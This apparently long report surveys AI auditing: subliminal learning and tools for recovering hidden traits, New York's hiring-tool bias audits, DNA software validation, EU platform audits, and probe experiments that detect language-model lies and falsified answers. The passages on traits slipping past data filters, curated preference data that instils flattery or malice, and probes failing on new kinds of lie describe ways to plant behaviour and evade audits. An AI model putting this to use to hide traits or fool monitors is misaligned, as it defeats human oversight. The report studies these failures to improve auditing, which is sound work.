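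A dataset can also carry the trait when the student shows no sign of it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's trait from datasets that had not affected the student. Two Llama models that had seemed almost immune picked up the trait after small changes to the training, such as adding 16 random tokens to the opening instruction. So a developer who tests a dataset on one student learns only how it affects that model under that training method.

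### Searching for a trait without knowing what it is

Since reading the data doesn't work, researchers have looked for the trait in how a model responds to the data. Hadley and Gultepe compared a model's activations on the owl numbers with its activations on ordinary numbers, and found no trace of the animal. They then looked at the gradients, which are the changes the data would make to the model in training. They found a trace there when they had created the teacher's trait by altering its activations directly, but not when they had used a written instruction. They also needed to know in advance which animals to look for.

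Hu and colleagues tried to recover the teacher's instruction from its output. In theory, no other instruction predicts that output better. Their method, SALVE, first searches for a string of numbers that works as an instruction. It then asks the model to put the string into words and keeps the wording that best predicts the output. Of 20 instructions recovered this way, 18 named the right animal. Seven other search methods recovered none in 20 attempts each, though an earlier method of the same type recovered 17.

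Egan and colleagues take several datasets that the same teacher produced for different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each, and compare how the weights changed. A skill such as summarising changes the weights a lot for some tasks and little for others, while the trait should change them similarly every time. Their method, STIFLE, finds the most consistent direction of change. When they amplified the change in that direction, the model began to mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. When they removed it, the preference went away and the model performed its tasks about as well as before.

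Neither method is ready to certify a dataset. SALVE's wording can include invented details, and one instruction can describe only the most prominent effect. STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, and a person must interpret it. Egan and colleagues tried it on one model, with animal preferences that were always present, so it might miss a trait that appears only after a trigger. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), which predates both methods, describes a behaviour that none of the researchers' audits of the finished model detected. However, auditors could find and remove traits tied to particular words after training.

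Testing the student for only one suspected trait can also miss a larger change in another. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained after training. In 75.3% of cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

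### Failures that a better filter would not fix

A better filter could fix some of these failures. If a classifier lets a hazardous biology paper through or removes a harmless one, it has misjudged content in the text. Poisoned documents are much harder to find, but a better filter could catch them too, because each one contains part of what the attacker wants the model to learn. Developers can improve their classifiers, filter smaller units of text and search the whole dataset instead of a sample.

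Even a filter that makes no mistakes cannot stop a user from pasting facts missing from the training data into a prompt, so developers need safeguards that work while people use the model.

In subliminal learning, a filter could judge the content of every example correctly and still let the trait through. The trait depends on slight patterns across thousands of examples and on the weights of the model that learns from them. The same list of numbers can change one model's preferences but not another's, so a filter cannot detect the trait from the list alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the related open question of whether models might develop dangerous abilities by combining facts from documents that a filter correctly judged harmless.

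Gisler and colleagues suggest that provenance tracking and direct tests of the source model may still work. This is sensible because a teacher model's preference for owls is much easier to recognise in the model itself than in the numbers it generates. A developer who knows which model generated a dataset can ask that model about its preferences and avoid using the dataset to train a student with the same starting weights.

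However, the provenance record would need to include exactly how the model was set up when it produced the data, not just the model's name. In most of these experiments, the teacher was an ordinary model with a hidden instruction, and a developer who tested it without that instruction would have found nothing wrong. If the harmful tendency is subtler than a favourite animal, testing the teacher is also difficult because hidden aims are generally hard to detect in a finished model.

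Hu and colleagues also studied a case where neither precaution would be enough. They started with an existing collection of 740,000 pairs of answers, each marked to show which answer was better. Without adding any new text, they used a model to select 25,000 pairs that fitted an instruction to flatter the user or to be malicious. Training on these pairs moved models towards that behaviour, including models unrelated to the one that made the selection. SALVE recovered a recognisable description of the trait for almost every model, and almost never did so for randomly chosen pairs. A provenance record could correctly list the source of every pair and still give no warning unless it also stated who had chosen the pairs and how.

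## Audits required by law: hiring tools, DNA software and online platforms

Some governments require companies to have their finished systems audited. New York City was the first to require this for commercial AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools and publish the results. A yearly audit should find a problem much sooner than the audits of the US health-care score and the Dutch student-grant checks did. But few New York employers have published one, and the published audits omit much of what an applicant would need to know.

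### What employers have to do

Employers use software to rank applications, score recorded interviews and test personality, and some of it works badly. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a tutoring company settled a federal lawsuit that accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. A reporter testing an AI interview app answered every question in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English.

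New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the product. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work* that the city put these duties on employers rather than on the companies that make the software, mainly because most of those companies are probably based outside its jurisdiction.

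The notice must tell applicants that they can ask for a different selection process. The employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant, so other applicants may be unable to apply without being assessed by the software.

The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical maximum of $547,500, based on one violation every day for a year at the top rate. But the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so the real maximum is unclear. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

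### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women and passes 50 men and 40 women to the next stage. The selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women. Dividing each by the higher rate gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

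Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. An employer with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

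Many tools give applicants a score and leave the decision to the employer. To audit such a tool, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. In the following hypothetical case, the auditor would report perfect equality even though the employer interviews three times as many men as women.

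| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Scored in the top 20 and got an interview | 15 (15%) | 5 (5%) | 0.33 |

### What the auditor can ignore

An auditor can meet the law's requirements without testing whether the tool predicts job performance. A lottery would usually pass, because a random draw selects about the same share of every large group. The interview app that gave answers in German a score for English could also pass if it was equally unreliable for everyone. The employer's notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, but the law doesn't require anyone to check that the tool measures them.

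The auditor also doesn't have to look at age, disability, pregnancy or religion. If the tutoring company did reject older applicants, a Local Law 144 audit would probably not have revealed it, because the company would have rejected older people of both sexes. The law also doesn't require the auditor to examine what the process is like for applicants, such as whether a deaf person can complete a recorded interview.

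An auditor may leave out any group making up less than 2% of the data. This rule has a sound statistical purpose, because in a group of five people a single decision changes the selection rate by 20 percentage points. But it also means audits often give no result for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason.

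Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave other decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required calculations, however, are simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), of the auditing company Eticas.ai, describe a program they built to do this. They regard the law's tests as a minimum and want other cities and states to improve on them.

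### Why silence is impossible to interpret

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Suppose two employers use the same program to score applications. One gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions and a recruiter's opinion 40%, while the other does the reverse. Only the first employer needs an audit, and applicants cannot see the difference. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

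Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of these, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and the proportions among them were similar, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

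It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. But Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer doesn't use a hiring tool of this kind.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool is not covered.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
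- It notifies applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these employers are breaking the law and others aren't. An outsider can count the employers that comply but can't calculate the compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It affects enforcement as well as research, since neither a rejected applicant nor a city inspector can tell from an employer's website whether it has broken the law.

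The study looked only at employers likely to hire Cornell students, a few months after the law took effect, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even so, the employers' replies to a follow-up survey suggest that their freedom to interpret the law matters a great deal. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The law did change that employer's practice, but the change helps applicants only if the people who now make the decisions are less biased than the software was, and employers don't have to publish anything about bias in human decisions.

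Applicants are also supposed to use the audits to decide where to apply. The students typically clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. None of the audit reports they found explained the results well enough to guide a decision. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

### What the published audits contain

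Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours for every audit from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit, although more than 98% use software to manage applications. This gap indicates how little of the hiring process the audits cover, but it doesn't measure lawbreaking, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

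Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. The law lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to have published results from the same analysis. This may be legal, but an applicant to Pfizer learns little from those results about how Pfizer uses the tool.

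Another 16% of reports used test data, which the law permits when there are too few real records. In one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. As with the lottery, random scores should give impact ratios close to 1, and they contain no information about the tool's effect on real people. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

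Missing information was a more common problem. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of audits had gaps of this kind. In several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group:

lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

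highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose the tool that passed 40 of 100 women also screened 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the tool's selection rate for women would be 26.7% (40 of 150) if it rejected them all and 60% (90 of 150) if it passed them all. With the men's rate still at 50%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, compared with the published 0.8.

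When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even so, a published ratio above 0.8 is not reassuring if much of the data is missing.

The published results look mostly good. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, but each audit contains ratios for many groups, and a single low one was enough for the audit to be counted. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because comparing ten small groups with whichever one did best will sometimes produce a low ratio by chance. In 59% of the sets of results with a low ratio, Gerchick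 and colleagues saw no clear pattern as to which groups did worse. In the other 41%, the tool favoured white applicants over a group of non-white applicants.

The good results are also hard to trust because some audits are never published or are later taken down. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including people who conduct these audits. Some said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not find out why.

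Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense for an employer. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence in court, whereas an employer that publishes nothing risks only a city fine. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more than the fine. The federal settlement they cite, with the tutoring company, was for $365,000, which is less than their theoretical maximum fine for a year. But the argument also depends on the chance of being fined, which was very small.

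The auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. Employers usually rent these tools, so the vendor holds much of the relevant information, and the law does not require the vendor to share it. The interviews also revealed wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing system.

The law did give researchers more than a hundred audits to study. Before 2023, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Wright and colleagues think the law's most promising effect is that it makes employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. They also acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

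### Seventeen possible breaches instead of one

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the review's main conclusion, that enforcement was "ineffective".

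The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these audits and so has an interest in the subject.

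The 17 are possible breaches that nobody has ruled on, and one company may account for several. The comparison still reflects badly on the department, because these cases should have been easy. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits, so the department only had to read the documents. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

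The department found few other cases because it relied mainly on complaints. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

In its reply, the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But an agency that waits for complaints and doesn't receive most of them will have little evidence either way. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller's office believed that the department is allowed to but rarely does. Since the department cited a lack of resources rather than a lack of legal power, it could probably have done more.

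It agreed to ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding unreported breaches, or to fully investigate the 17 possible breaches, so an employer that published nothing still had little reason to worry.

Since then, the department has gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who took over in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The warning suggests that companies now take the department more seriously, but it isn't evidence that the department has begun to check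 audits properly.

### DNA software that met its standard

New York gave its auditors few instructions, but US forensic laboratories have had a formal standard for testing DNA software since 2020. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found that laboratories could meet the standard without achieving its purpose.

Probabilistic genotyping software helps analyse DNA from crime scenes, especially samples that contain DNA from several people. An analyst gives the program the sample, the defendant's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The program calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. By March 2025, police laboratories and others around the world had used one such program, STRmix, in more than 690,000 criminal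 cases, according to its makers.

Each laboratory has to test DNA software before using it in real cases. Jin and colleagues treat this testing as an audit. One purpose is to find the conditions under which the software works acceptably, because its performance depends on how many people's DNA is in the sample, how much DNA there is in total and how much came from each person. A laboratory might show that its results are dependable for samples with DNA from up to three people, but not five.

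Limits on the range of samples a laboratory has tested can protect defendants. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded the DNA software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In a third, the court admitted some results and rejected others.

The standard, ASB 018, is supposed to make laboratories set limits wherever the software fails. Jin and colleagues examined five published reports and judged that all five could count as compliant. But the laboratories had avoided describing errors as failures and had set no limits based on them. They had mostly tested the software by itself, although the analyst's choices and the laboratory's equipment also affect the result. They also left out details an outsider would need to check their claims.

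Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard, which leaves important terms undefined and requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters. A laboratory can do that with little or no testing. This vagueness matters in court because a judge may treat compliance as a sign of quality. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

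Five reports are too few to show how common these gaps are, and a laboratory may have done tests that it didn't describe. The study also doesn't show that the software gave a wrong answer in any case. But it counters the idea that New York's main mistake was having no detailed standard, because ASB 018 came from a recognised standards body that follows rules on openness and consensus, and it still let laboratories decide how much testing was enough.

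### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines since 2024, as Holstege and colleagues note in their study of the Dutch student-grant formula. The requirement covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services qualify, so a platform cannot exempt itself as a New York employer can.

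Article 37 of the Act also gives auditors more power. A platform must let them see relevant data, enter its premises and question its staff. The auditors must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unlike New York's law, the Act requires a response to a bad result. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditors make recommendations, and the platform has one month to adopt measures or explain why it won't.

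The platform still chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor judges whether the platform has complied with the Act, and many of the platform's duties are to assess its own risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An auditor can confirm that a platform has assessed the risks to children without measuring what its recommendation system shows to a 13-year-old. An outsider can test that more directly by opening accounts and recording what appears, but cannot see the platform's internal records. The yearly audit and independent tests of the service are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

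### Audit-washing and stronger remedies

Critics worry that a weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because it makes a system look safer or fairer than anyone has shown it to be. This is called audit-washing, and Gerchick and colleagues found several examples in New York. One audit, based entirely on test data, came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. A vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had given a failing result.

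An auditor who wants a favourable result also has some freedom to choose the data or model version that produces one. An employer can look for an auditor who is likely to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues discuss both risks but do not show how often either occurs.

Audit-washing does harm only if someone believes the audit. Job applicants are unlikely to, because so few of them could find one. Employers choosing software are more likely to rely on a vendor's claims, and judges have given weight to compliance with a standard. The public may also have been misled. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news reports said it required companies to prove that their hiring software was not sexist or racist, which it has never done.

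The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argued in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that a focus on audits draws attention away from stronger remedies, such as prohibiting harmful uses, and can strengthen the largest technology companies. On this view, a city that requires employers to measure bias in hiring software has already accepted that they may use it.

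Local Law 144 fits this description in some ways. It sets no limit on bias, and it leaves applicants to protect themselves with information that is hard to find. But the claim that audits displace stronger remedies holds only if a stronger remedy was available. Employers and vendors managed to narrow even a law about publishing statistics, and would presumably have fought harder against a ban. The audit law also did not stop the New York City Council from later passing an outright ban on personalised pricing, in which a company uses personal data to charge customers different prices.

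An audit can also provide evidence for a stronger remedy, such as the compensation that followed the Dutch student-grant audit. AI Now's criticism is more convincing when a law requires only an audit, because a bad result then has no consequences unless someone outside the process acts on it.

### Accredited auditors, fixed standards and public results

Many researchers and auditors reply that the failures in New York are reasons to improve audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the 2022 study of the field, recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, public disclosure of the main findings, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly with accreditation. Others have since proposed similar measures for companies that develop the most advanced AI.

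A fixed standard would limit what the auditor can choose. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who have conducted audits under Local Law 144, proposes that auditors check systems against criteria derived from the law. Gerchick and colleagues also want published rules for deciding when a system passes. Such rules would prevent auditors from making up their own definition of a pass, but the DNA study shows that the rules must be specific. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards state who is responsible for each task and the minimum amount of testing. They also want people outside the laboratories to help write the standards, since the laboratories prefer flexibility.

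Disclosure is the easiest part to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish the audits in one place and keep the old ones. In New York, some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as an earlier one, so the earlier results were lost unless someone had saved a copy. The researchers also recommend that employers register an audit before they start using a tool. The agency could then look for missing registrations instead of waiting for complaints.

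Accreditation is meant to exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it would not by itself remove the incentive to please the client, since accredited auditors still want to be rehired. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests what might help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by factories regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

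This is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, and that honest audits can reduce harm. But the factories faced a legal limit on emissions and a regulator that could punish them. An honest auditor in New York has no such limit to enforce. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even a somewhat arbitrary one. A minimum would still not show whether a tool can identify good workers, and an employer might meet it by adjusting scores without improving the tool.

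Wright and colleagues think the most important change is to stop letting employers decide whether the law covers them. They would apply the law to any system that uses applicants' data to score or rank them, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. An employer that used such a system and published no audit would then clearly be breaking the law.

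## What an auditor can detect with given access, data and computing power

A stricter law than New York's would have to specify what auditors can demand from a company. They might ask for more test cases, more access to the model's internals or more computing power, and the best choice depends on the harm they are looking for. Some harms are so rare, or affect so few people, that even a competent and honest auditor will probably miss them.

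### Rare failures

Suppose an auditor tests a system n times and sees no failures. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can reject any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains possible satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n.

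If an auditor runs 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If people then use the system a million times, as many as 1,000 failures would be consistent with the audit. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure. A true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 failures in a million uses, but an auditor who ran 3,000 tests would have a 74% chance of seeing none.

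Drug safety specialists use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one sex or age group. If only 30 of the auditor's 3,000 tests involve people from a minority group, the upper limit for that group is about 10%.

The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the ways people use the system. An auditor who deliberately tries difficult cases will usually find more failures, but can't use a clean result to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

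Sampling is a particular problem for language models because people use them so much. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They propose forecasting the failures that a test is too small to reveal. A query that the model refuses once may still get a harmful answer if someone sends it several hundred times. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test query, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate to the worst query among the much larger number that users would send.

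Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, based on tests of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of tests, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, which could give a developer false confidence. This method of forecasting also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones. It has worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, so a test of 1,000 queries could support a forecast for a million queries but not for billions.

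Most of these experiments read the probabilities of particular words directly from the model. An auditor who can see only the text would have to send each query many times, which takes much more computing power. Some newer methods also use the model's activations to guide the search for rare failures, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). An auditor with better access can therefore get more information from the same number of tests.

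### Small groups

A bias audit has to measure a difference between two groups, and both measurements are uncertain. If groups of n₁ and n₂ people have selection rates r₁ and r₂, the typical random error in the gap between them, called the standard error, is:

standard error = √[r₁(1 − r₁) ÷ n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂) ÷ n₂]

For the hiring tool that passed 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the standard error of the difference in selection rates is √(0.0025 + 0.0024) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The table compares that audit with one of 10,000 men and 10,000 women at the same selection rates.

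| | 100 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard error | 7 points | 0.7 points |
| 95% range for the true gap | −3.7 to 23.7 points | 8.6 to 11.4 points |
| True gap that an audit would detect 80% of the time | about 20 points | about 2 points |

The smaller audit cannot rule out that the tool treats the sexes equally or even slightly favours women, but the larger one leaves little doubt that it favours men. Testing 100 times as many people makes the estimate only ten times as precise, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people tested.

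An auditor measuring how often a medical model misses a disease can use only the patients who have it, so the usable sample can be much smaller than the group. If 5% of a group of 1,000 patients have the disease, the miss rate is calculated from 50 people. A measured rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in either direction.

In a very small group, even the most extreme result cannot be statistically significant. Suppose a tool rejects half of all applicants and all four applicants from one group. Four rejections out of four would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for different group sizes and rejection rates. If the tool rejected 80% of all applicants, for example, rejecting every member of a group could be significant only if the group had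 at least 14 members.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows how much the chance of detection rises with group size. The researchers planted a gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes, and their test confirmed it in about 9% of runs for a group of five people and about 95% for a group of 120.

Combining characteristics creates many small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two categories of disability make 80 combinations, so 8,000 applicants would average only 100 per group. If the tool treated everyone equally, an auditor who tested all 80 groups at the 5% threshold would still expect about four false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but make real gaps harder to detect. This supports Hans de Zwart's objection in Amsterdam that nobody could check every combination of characteristics for bias.

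Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that an audit can find no gap for at least three reasons: there is none, the group is too small, or the auditor examined the wrong features. They tested the last possibility on synthetic patients, using a method meant to identify the cause of a gap. With the correct proxies, the method was right in all 144 cases. With the wrong proxies, it failed in all 48 cases where the model was the cause, and its output contained no warning.

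When a group is too small to test, the sensible response is to report it as unresolved. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the group's size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected, and looking for other evidence, such as how the procedure works, which features it uses and what staff actually do. In the Dutch student-grant case, for example, someone could have questioned the points for living near one's parents without first counting any students.

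### Comparing access, data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments that varied an auditor's access, data and computing power together. Their auditors were probes, small neural networks trained on examples with known answers. The researchers changed how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had, and ran each combination 64 times.

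A neural network processes an input through a series of layers to produce an answer. With the least access, a probe could use only the answer. With more access, it could also use the numerical scores behind the answer, then the hidden layer closest to the output, and then layers progressively closer to the input.

In one task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data, some with large gaps and some with small ones, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. (An error of 0.10 means misjudging the gap by ten percentage points.)

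Access beyond the model's outputs added little because the gap is a difference between two averages of those outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. Computing power may have helped partly because the experiment required the probe to learn from examples how to estimate a gap, whereas a human auditor can subtract one average from the other.

Access mattered much more when the probe was used to detect falsified answers. The researchers used 1,500 small models and imagined a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input. They chose this other input to be as similar as possible to the real one while producing the opposite answer with similar confidence.

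The probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Probes given only the answers stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had, because a plausible "yes" looks the same whether the model gave it to this applicant or to another.

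Access to the numerical score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues think the first layer helps because it contains information about the input that later layers lose. But even with all these gains, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, so an auditor who saw every layer would still often have been wrong.

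The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used an existing dataset in which a user asks whether a statement is true and the model is told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe was given the question and the answer but not the instructions. The table gives average AUROCs; the first figure is calculated by subtracting the reported improvement.

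| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. A company could therefore give this kind of auditor most of the benefit of full access by revealing a single layer. But the results varied between models. Probes that used only the text of the answers scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. On Mistral's model, deeper layers kept improving the results, and extra data could make up for missing access.

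These probes were much worse at detecting new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. In one new test, a harmful request pressured the models into giving a different answer from their usual one, and the probes for two models did no better than chance.

When the probe could see hidden layers, more data usually made it slightly worse at detecting new lies, and for some kinds of lie, so did more access. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive rather than lying in general. An auditor investigating a real model is unlikely to have labelled examples of the deception in question, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to the auditor's performance than 0.99.

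### How far these results apply

The models in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from artificial data. A commercial hiring tool may process a whole CV or a recorded interview, so the exact figures do not apply to it. The language models were realistic in size, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on one objective with a standard dataset. Many of their graphs also show the best of the 64 runs, and an auditor with only one attempt could not count on matching that result. But a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

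The broad pattern is easier to trust, because extra queries help an auditor measure a model's outputs but not check whether those outputs are genuine. A regulator could reasonably accept extra queries in place of deeper access for a fairness audit, but not when investigating whether answers were falsified.

The experiments also left out training data, internal documents and conversations with staff. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 Scientific American article by Krywko, reports the views of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that without it a million documents are as useless as none.

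Outsiders with few resources can still answer some useful questions. In a US employment discrimination case, the person suing may have to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory method that worked about as well. For an AI system, this seems to require training an alternative model, which few applicants could afford. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to show that such a model could exist.

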